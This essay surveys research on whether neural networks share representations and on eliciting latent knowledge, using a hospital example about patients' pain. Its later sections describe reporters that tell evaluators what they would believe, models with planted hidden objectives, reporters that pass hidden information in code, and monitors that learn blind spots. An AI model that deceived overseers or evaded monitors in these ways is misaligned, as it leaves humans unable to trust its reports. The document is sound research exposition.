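Similarity scores between networks can rise for reasons unrelated to the world. Some measures show similarity between unrelated data when the lists of numbers being compared are long. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 30-layer networks have 900 chances of a lucky result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times to measure the scores that chance alone produces.

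Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those items are.

Even agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. In a collection of millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for ten neighbours between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.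 Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The paper concludes that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

Part of this fall comes from a stricter test, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, while ten out of 15 million are fewer than one in a million. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the studies reach conflicting conclusions largely because their tests differ in strength. They also find that the correction for chance can remove a trend, and in one family of language models it reversed one, from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared a fixed layer instead of the best match, the trend stayed positive, so they regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

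*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes a third possibility, that networks share the relations between items but not the distances. Its evidence includes overlap between networks in the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language networks joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the neighbour score, although it appears to capture global structure.

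Researchers also disagree about whether similarity still increases as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that similarity to vision models levelled off among recent ones when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this levelling off to short, noisy captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between 21 language models' general knowledge and their similarity to a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. Skill at mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with similarity. The highest similarity scores exceeded 0.3, well below the roughly 0.5 that Herbst and colleagues found between networks trained on the same type of data.

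The training method matters too. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* reports that a text network with 109 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. Some of the gap between vision models and language models may therefore come from training language models to predict the next word.

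The evidence for some shared geometry is good, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming. But it adds that nobody agrees on what the networks converge to, which might be the structure of the world or the habits of the people who took the pictures and wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement about broad categories. If every network had a human concept of pain, translation would be easier. But if ten networks learned from the same textbooks that the cheap drug is painless, their agreement would be little better evidence than the same answer from one network.

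### Networks that predict what happens next

Networks that predict the effects of actions are closer to the world models in the hospital example. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of the same design for five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and handling a rope. Each predictor received its images through a different, already trained vision network. Most were transformers, the design behind today's language models, and one was a ResNet, an older design that scans images with small filters.

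The predictors that used transformers generally became more alike as training went on, but the one that used the ResNet remained different. It was also usually worse at planning. When the task was to push an object, it succeeded in 26 per cent of trials, compared with 90 per cent for the reference predictor. Its poor planning could explain why it remained different, since the hypothesis concerns good predictors. But in one maze the ResNet predictor succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, slightly more than three of the transformer predictors, and its geometry was still the least similar to the reference.

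Li and colleagues also used a small trained adapter to join layers from one predictor to layers from another. For several pairs of good predictors, the combination could still plan with only a limited loss in performance. This is better evidence of shared concepts than neighbour scores are, because the second predictor's layers must use what the first predictor's layers encode. However, the adapter may account for some of this success, and the predictors shared a design and learned the same tasks. A maze also has few facts that matter to planning but never appear in later observations.

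### Neurons that people can read

To compare concepts directly, researchers have to find them inside each network. Single neurons long seemed a poor place to look because many responded to unrelated things. One neuron in a vision network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts that the neurons seemed to mix.

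Several studies in 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a language model's workings about as compactly with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence of tangled neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job if one counts their positive and negative activations separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

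*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, but most of them represent concepts related to that fact.

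Readable neurons don't necessarily make a whole network easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of one prediction may therefore involve more neurons in a better model.

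These results are about how easy each network is to interpret, and two networks that are easy to interpret can still disagree. One hospital program might have a neuron for pain that is active for patients on the cheap drug, while another has an equally clear neuron for pain that is inactive for them. The staff would at least discover the disagreement, which they might miss if both programs were hard to interpret. One program might also use a single neuron for pain while another uses separate ones for burning, aching and fear.

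In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a model that has had further training with the same neuron in the original model. They find that the further training reuses functions the neurons already had. This makes it easier to track a concept as a company updates its model, but it provides no evidence about models that different companies trained from scratch.

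### Planets without gravity

A network can also predict very well without the hidden variables that a scientist would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their suns. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in the planets' positions in new solar systems. Vafa and colleagues then gave the network some further training to output the force on each planet, and had a program search for a simple formula that fitted its answers. By Newton's law, the force is

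F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The search instead returned formulas that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

They found something similar with the board game Othello. After training a network to predict legal moves, they trained it further to reconstruct the board. Its boards were often wrong, but many of them allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The network had apparently kept the information it needed for its predictions and lost some of the rest. This is a reason to doubt that a model that learns to predict charts well will also learn about pain.

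One reply is that predicting planets' positions doesn't require knowing the forces on them. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity, and a network could likewise fit a curve to a planet's earlier positions and extend it. Newton's law is more useful for other tasks, such as predicting the path of a comet that passes close to a planet. Huh and colleagues' argument implies that a network trained on many such tasks would have fewer alternatives to Newton's law. The further training also tests which patterns a network learns easily from a few examples, and the network may have contained information about forces that this method failed to draw out.

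The experiment also doesn't show that networks disagree with each other, since a hundred of them might all learn ellipses. But their agreement wouldn't help someone who cared about forces. Similarly, a hospital program could learn the typical course of a recovery without representing what the patient feels.

### The same picture drawn in two ways

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that had the same output but were developed in different ways. The first set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. A small network generates each picture by calculating a colour for every point. Kumar and colleagues took networks that drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple, then trained new networks of the same design in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

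The two networks draw the same skull, but their internal structures are very different. In the Picbreeder network, changing one connection opens and closes the mouth as a unit, and changing another makes an eye wink. The trained copy has no comparable part for the mouth, and changing a connection tends to distort several parts of the picture at once.

These tiny networks each had to draw only one picture, so nothing in the training rewarded the copy for representing the mouth as a distinct feature. Training a network to draw thousands of skulls with open and closed mouths would reward this more. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about large models, but it refutes the general claim that equal outputs imply equal internal variables. Koepke and colleagues cite it for the similar point that networks can work alike while their representations differ. Similarly, a program that a hospital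 trained only on routine operations might not represent pain separately, because it would never have to distinguish pain from everything that usually accompanies it.

### Too many explanations

So far we have assumed that researchers can discover which variables a network uses. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine completely. For a network that computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, they searched every part and found 85 that could do the whole job alone. They could interpret each of these as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average, giving over 45,000 explanations in total. They also started from proposed algorithms and looked for neurons that carry them out, and again found that several incompatible algorithms fitted.

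Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. An engineer who wants to repair a circuit might be satisfied with any of the 45,000 explanations. That isn't enough for the hospital, because one explanation of its program might include a variable for pain and another might not.

This problem is worse if researchers can use any mapping between a network and an algorithm. A standard test copies part of the network's internal state from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with unrestricted mappings, and under mild assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm. They demonstrated this on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences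 such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with the right name. Untrained models can't do this task, but with a flexible enough mapping they matched an algorithm for it with 100 per cent accuracy.

With such a mapping, someone who believes N and someone who believes F could each find their own model inside the same hospital program. The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as weighted sums of neurons. This keeps the mapping from computing the concept itself, but a network may encode a concept in a way that no weighted sum captures, so people have to decide how much complexity to allow. A sensible minimum is to test each mapping on an untrained network too, because if it works equally well there, it isn't evidence of what the trained network learned.

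Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as another identification problem, because tests on a network rule out some explanations but leave a class of others that those tests can't tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Intervening on a network can reveal differences that observing it does not, so they want researchers to state which interventions they used and which explanations remain. The hospital has an advantage with a program because it can copy it, run it a million times and change any neuron, which it can't do with a patient.

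### An experiment with known hidden facts

A more decisive experiment would use a simulated hospital whose programmers know every hidden fact. Each simulated patient has a variable that plays the role of pain and normally affects the pulse, the face and later answers. Patients receive one of three drugs:

- Drug A leaves the signs of pain visible.
- Drug B removes them from the charts, but the training data include brain recordings that reveal the pain in some of these patients.
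- Drug C removes every trace of pain from the training data.

Researchers would train perhaps fifty networks that differ in design, random starting point and share of the data, and keep those that predict equally well. Using only patients on drug A, they would look for a weighted sum of each network's neurons that matches pain. They would then apply each sum to patients on the other drugs and compare the resulting estimates with each other and with the patients' actual pain. Unlike neighbour scores, this would measure whether the networks agree about particular facts.

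The comparison needs a baseline because if two networks each classify 90 per cent of patients, chosen at random, as being in pain, their classifications will match for 82 per cent of patients (0.9² + 0.1²). The researchers should also repeat the procedure on untrained networks.

If the trained networks agree about drug B and are right, learning to predict leads different systems to the same hidden fact when the data contain evidence of it. That would be encouraging for translation. If they disagree, how well a network predicts is a poor guide to what it represents, even when the data could have shown what the right answer was.

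Even if all the networks agreed about drug C, their agreement would not be evidence about pain, because their training records would be the same whether the drug blocked pain or only its signs.

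## Whether an AI can be made to report facts that no one can check

A program may have a good variable for pain and still be of little use to the hospital if nobody can find that variable. Staff can ask the program instead, and train it to answer correctly when they know the answers, but they need it to keep answering correctly when they don't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and gave its standard example.

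### A diamond in a vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, which an AI operates. The AI uses a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible plan of action and outputs the video the camera would record next. The AI searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. But some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted videos for those plans look just as good.

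To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor presumably has to represent the fake or the picture somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on simple scenes, where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly about complicated ones.

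Let *s* be the predictor's internal state and v(s) the video it predicts. Training could produce either of two reporters:

direct translator: answer = T(s)

human simulator: answer = H(v(s))

Here *T* translates the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms, and *H* computes what a person would conclude from the video. People judge the training scenes correctly, so T(s) = H(v(s)) for all of them, and both reporters have the same training loss (the error that training reduces). Their answers differ only when a video would fool people. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training scenes, training favours the wrong reporter, because a human simulator that copies the mistakes matches every label, while the direct translator gets ten of them "wrong".

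N and F are two models of the world, whereas the vault example has one predictor, which probably contains the missing fact. The training data leave open only which reporter has learned to read that fact. A single scene that fooled people could distinguish the two reporters if people later discovered its true outcome, but nobody ever discovers the true outcome of the most dangerous scenes.

Christiano and colleagues list some informal signs that a predictor "knows" a fact. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand, and it matters to the accuracy of the predictions. Some feature of the predictor's calculations also tracks the fact, and this tracking improves the predictions. A theft from the vault can meet these conditions. If the predictor has learned only from charts, a forgotten agony can't meet them, because representing it would not improve any prediction, but it might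 meet them if the predictor has also learned from brain recordings.

Friedl and colleagues proved theorems about this problem. They call an answer honest if the agent's own model makes it the most probable one. If the people who evaluate the answers make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs as well as possible simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates them, provided that the method has no preference among agents that perform equally well. This second theorem does not establish how often that happens, and it does not rule out success by methods that look inside the agent or favour one kind of reporter for some other reason.

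### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for such methods by playing a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a conceivable case in which that training would produce a human simulator. A single case, even an unlikely one, defeats the proposal, because the researchers want a method they could still trust with systems far more capable than people.

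The first proposals train the reporter on richer data. An employee could secretly operate the vault, try to fool her colleagues and then label the scene herself. A reporter that simulates her colleagues would get these scenes wrong. A reporter that draws the best conclusion any person could draw from the video would get them right, but it would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people the physics before they label the scenes. However, training a network to predict well may take far less computing than producing explanations people can follow, so the predictor could still use physics that people don't understand. People could also adopt the predictor's model of the world, but they couldn't label the scenes if that model contains nothing they recognise as a diamond, which may be the case.

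Another approach is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the less the predictor's concepts resemble human ones, the longer the dictionary has to be. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits. If the predictor represents solid objects, the dictionary might take only 10,000 bits, and the penalty would favour the translator. But the dictionary might take ten million bits if the predictor represents only physical fields, in which case the penalty would favour the simulator.

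Christiano and colleagues have more hope for a penalty on computing time. The translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to draw its own inferences from the video. The penalty fails if the training scenes are so easy that drawing those inferences takes less time than searching an enormous predictor. A variant penalises reporters that wait for the last stages of the predictor's calculation, where the video appears. They give a counterexample in which a careful thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it may not yet have computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but its calculation already implies that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalised for waiting can answer "safe" at that point.

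People could also compare the reporter's answers about many scenes. If two thefts are nearly identical but only one is visible on camera, a reporter that mentions only the visible one looks suspicious. But a bad reporter might give whatever answers pass every check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false answers would always pass, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They admit this argument is "very far from watertight", because finding those answers might take more computing than telling the truth.

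In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited the public to submit proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it overcame all the counterexamples already listed. The organisers then published new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

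One family of proposals would reward varied answers. If two scenes have the same video but the diamond is safe in only one of them, the direct translator gives different answers and the human simulator doesn't. But a reporter can also produce variety by using the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that people would consider compatible with the video. On the ward, if people thought that 5 per cent of quiet patients were in pain, this reporter would report pain for 5 per cent of them, whether or not those patients were in pain.

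The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter for varied answers if they helped a second AI guess the predictor's state, so random answers would not be rewarded. The reporter could still pass on information in code, for example through its choice of words. Organisers can remove variation in wording, but the reporter could then hide the code in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. More realistically, it could use details of a possible break-in that the video does not settle.

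Another winning proposal used the example of a thief who slides a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on until the screen moves too fast to see. At that point a human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the world has hardly changed. Penalising such jumps would favour the direct translator if similar states of the predictor always represented similar states of the world. But if the predictor stores its description of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state while greatly changing what it represents.

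Counterexamples of this kind show only that a method can fail. Several require a simulator that is both simpler and faster than the translator, and nobody knows how common that is in real networks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements made under different levels of oversight, then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had earlier considered a similar idea and objected that no training example comes from the ideal evaluator, so the training doesn't determine what the model does when it has to imitate one.

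### Making any set of answers come out true

Researchers could try to exclude human simulators by requiring every answer to be a true description of the predictor's state, according to some dictionary, but this requirement excludes almost nothing unless they also limit the dictionary. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the same problem for language in general in the 1970s and set it out in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981).

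Suppose Ann and Ben are in pain, and Cal and Dee are not. Now change what the words refer to. Let "Ann" refer to Cal and "Cal" to Ann, let "Ben" refer to Dee and "Dee" to Ben, and let "in pain" apply to Cal and Dee. The sentence "Ann is in pain" is still true, because "Ann" now refers to Cal and "in pain" applies to Cal. "Cal is in pain" is still false. In general, if π is any reshuffling of the objects, *a* is an object and *P* is the group to which a word applies, then

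a ∈ P if and only if π(a) ∈ π(P)

Every sentence keeps its truth value even though the words refer to the wrong people. Putnam's model-theoretic argument goes further, using Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation. Given the right number of objects of any kind, one can then assign the words to those objects in a way that makes every sentence true. Putnam concluded that truth alone can't determine what words refer to.

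A large predictor has many internal states that the words in the staff's answers could refer to. If the answers are consistent, training could find a mapping from words to states that makes all of them true of the predictor, including those that are false about the patient. "The patient is comfortable" might refer to some pattern of activity that occurs whenever the patient is quiet. A reporter that used this mapping would in a sense be a translator, but it would be no more useful than a human simulator. A closely related finding is that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them is unrestricted.

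The usual reply is that causes and history limit what a word can refer to. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more sentences, which one can reinterpret like the rest. David Lewis and others replied that the theory requires a real causal link between the word and the thing, and that reinterpreting a sentence about the link doesn't create one.

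This reply works better for networks than for most human languages. Researchers can save copies of a network throughout training and look for the moment when a part that responds to diamonds first appears. They can also change that part and check whether the predicted video changes as it should. A dictionary that merely makes the answers true would usually fail these tests. But two patterns that have always occurred together may have almost the same history, so history may not show whether the program's pain variable stands for activity in a patient's sensory areas or for activity that spreads beyond them.

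### Flagging unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is one way to avoid translation. It checks only whether the predictor reached its prediction in the usual way. Normally the camera shows a diamond because there is one in front of it, but after a theft it shows one because someone has arranged for it to. The method looks for such differences in the network's internal activity, without anyone having to work out what they mean.

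A simple detector records internal measurements *x* in cases that people trust, then calculates their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together. Its score for a new case is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose one measurement tracks the diamond and another tracks its image. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and in trusted cases their correlation is 0.9. If both equal 2, the detector's score is about 2.1. If the first is −2 and the second is 2, the score is about 8.9. The detector flags the second case because the combination breaks the normal pattern, even though neither value is more extreme than before.

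On the ward, the detector wouldn't need a definition of pain. This is an advantage but also the method's main weakness, because the cheap drug might change many things besides pain. If the trusted cases include no patients on the cheap drug, the detector may flag every patient who takes it because the drug is new. If the trusted cases do include such patients, it may flag none of them, even if they are all in agony.

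### Consistency and quirks

The first well-known experiment on reading a language model's knowledge from its internal activity used consistency in place of human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer attached, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. If p⁺ is the probe's probability that "yes" is right and p⁻ its probability that "no" is right, training minimises the sum over all questions of

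[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalizes the probe for assigning one half to both. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 per cent more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that features other than knowledge can also have this kind of consistency. For any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, which is a perfect score.

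Farquhar and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to questions about whether film reviews were positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many learned to detect the added word instead. When the text mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. This is a small version of the human simulator, since a person's opinions can be as consistent as the facts.

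In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In one task, a model accepted a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt.

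They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers that the probe recovered is

(A − A_low) / (A_high − A_low)

where A is the probe's score, A_low is the score of a probe that follows Bob's errors and A_high that of one that follows Alice's knowledge. On Bob's hard questions, A_low averaged 0.53 and A_high 0.87. The best method recovered 75 per cent of this gap, which works out at a score of about 0.79. Without the step from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89 per cent. Contrast-consistent search recovered only 15 per cent when it learned from all the questions without labels. An anomaly detector that used only Alice's easy questions as its trusted cases distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with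 a score of 0.95.

These results show that a model can output a wrong answer while containing the right one, which a simple probe can often find. However, the models had presumably learned most of the facts before Mallen and colleagues added the quirk with a little further training, so the original knowledge may have been unusually easy to find. Anomaly detection also has limits. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors and found that some did very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

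### Models that explain other models

Since 2025 researchers have trained language models to describe the internal activity of other models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. In one test, researchers further trained a model on biographical facts and then asked oracles about them. The facts appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading, yet every oracle found more of them than an older method did. The oracles had been trained only on the original model, not on the copy that had learned the facts.

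Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, need no labelled answers. One model turns an activation *h* into a written explanation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Both models are trained to minimize the squared distance between *h* and its reconstruction. Anthropic uses this indirect test because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check an explanation directly.

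*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a test in which AI agents had to find a harmful hidden motive that researchers had given a model. Agents with the autoencoders did better than those without. The technology site Noqta gives the success rates as 12 to 15 per cent with the autoencoders and under 3 per cent without them, so even the agents that had them missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

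Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the test doesn't penalise false additions. If the second model ignores the word "comfortable" when reconstructing an activation, the first can add that word to every explanation without making the reconstruction worse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which the explanations were good enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. The experimenter concluded that this was mostly evidence that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. The two models may also develop private conventions that a person reading the explanation can't follow, much like the code in the counterexample to the prizewinners.

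Training can also make a reader worse at detecting what it is supposed to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models that have a secret word and avoid revealing it. Oracles trained on activations from these models could develop blind spots for particular concepts.

Sometimes looking inside a model isn't necessary. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares methods that read activations with simpler ones, such as asking trick questions or having the model write the user's side of a conversation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that already censor some topics, so the researchers didn't have to plant a secret. Asking one of these models whether its own answer was truthful was a strong way to catch its false statements.

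### Tests closer to the hospital's problem

The hospital's data would be less convenient than most test data. Nearly all its patients might be comfortable, other features might be easier to detect than pain, and some questions might have no answer that the program could work out. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods under each of these conditions. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from easy labelled questions.

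No method was reliable in all three situations. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether politicians' statements were true, most methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

In another test, the methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples of which at least 99 per cent were safe. Only one method, a probe trained on simple labelled comparisons of numbers, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a larger language model but 0.67 with a smaller one. Finally, the methods assigned about as much confidence to political value judgements as to mathematical answers. Combining methods helped in some cases but didn't solve any of the three problems.

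Some experiments involve facts that people can't judge from the material in front of them. One task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) is to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. Language models are much better at this than people. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether explanations of a model's activations reveal an essay writer's native language, out of nine possibilities. The paper also checks that this knowledge is hidden by asking the model directly in 32 different ways.

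But even here the experimenters had the answers, because the collections record who wrote each text. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the investigators didn't know what objective the model had, but the colleagues who planted it did. None of these experiments tests a fact that the experimenters had no way to check. Mallen and colleagues explain that such a test would be impractical because progress can't be measured without known answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could therefore fail unnoticed in use until the failure causes a disaster.

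A hospital could get somewhat closer by delaying the check. It could record the program's answers about a group of patients, then carry out the isolated forearm test and compare the two. This would show whether the program's answers are accurate in cases that nobody could have labelled when it gave them. The comparison still wouldn't cover pain in a patient too confused to squeeze.

### Why reassurance is worth less than a warning

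Suppose a reporter is correct for 90 per cent of patients in pain and 90 per cent of patients not in pain, among those whose pain the staff can check. The hospital then asks it whether the cheap drug leaves patients in agony. Let *t* be the probability that it answers this question as a direct translator, still with 90 per cent accuracy. Otherwise it simulates people, who would see a quiet patient and answer "no pain".

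If the answer is "no pain", the hospital should multiply its odds on F by

P("no pain" | F) / P("no pain" | N) = (1 − 0.9t) / (1 − 0.1t)

This is 1/9 if *t* is 1, about 0.58 if *t* is 0.5, and 1 if *t* is 0. A hospital with a credence of 6 per cent in F would lower it to 0.7 per cent if *t* is 1 and to 3.6 per cent if *t* is 0.5, and would keep it at 6 per cent if *t* is 0. The usual threshold is 5 per cent, so the hospital should switch to the cheap drug only if *t* is above about 0.21.

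If the answer is "pain", the ratio is

0.9t / 0.1t = 9

whatever *t* is, as long as it isn't zero. A human simulator would never give this answer, so only a direct translator could have produced it. The neighbouring hospital, which has a credence of 4 per cent in F, should raise it to about 27 per cent and buy the more expensive drug. A reporter that may be imitating people is therefore more useful for raising alarms than for dismissing them. Experiments on checkable cases can measure the 90 per cent, but they say much less about *t*.

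This calculation assumes that the simulator always gives the reassuring answer. If staff already suspected the cheap drug, a simulator might answer "pain", and the hospital would have to discount warnings as well. The calculation also assumes that the predictor has evidence about pain that a translator could report.

### A predictor with no variable for welfare

A predictor with no variable called pain can still contain enough information to determine whether pain is present. Christiano and colleagues consider people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes influenza, and an AI whose model contains viruses instead. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say miasma was present if the illness came from the process that people attribute to miasma, and absent if someone poisoned the guests. Similarly, a program that models only nerve cells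 could report pain if some combination of its variables plays the role that people attribute to pain.

If the predictor's state *s* contains no information about pain, better training of the reporter won't help, because every answer is a function of *s* and can't contain more information about pain than *s* does. If the cheap drug leaves half its patients in agony and *s* is unrelated to which half, any reporter that has to answer yes or no will be right for half the patients on average. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

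Ideally, the reporter would answer that the program can't tell, but current methods often don't produce that answer. The confidence that Canavan and colleagues found for value judgements suggests that a reporter could sound just as sure about pain when the predictor contains no information about it. Methods that don't use labels may also find a different concept from the intended one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested its method on which of two poems was better, where "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. If staff who believe N supplied the labels, the reporter would probably learn to repeat their view that quiet patients are comfortable.

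The staff can run a partial check by training a probe on awake patients whose pain they know. If no probe does better than chance, the program probably has no usable information about pain, even when pain has visible signs.

Even a clear variable for pain may not be evidence about the drug. Of two programs that learned only from charts, one might arrive at N and the other at F by accident. A perfect direct translator would report no pain from the first and agony from the second. Both reports would be honest, but neither should change the hospital's credence in F.
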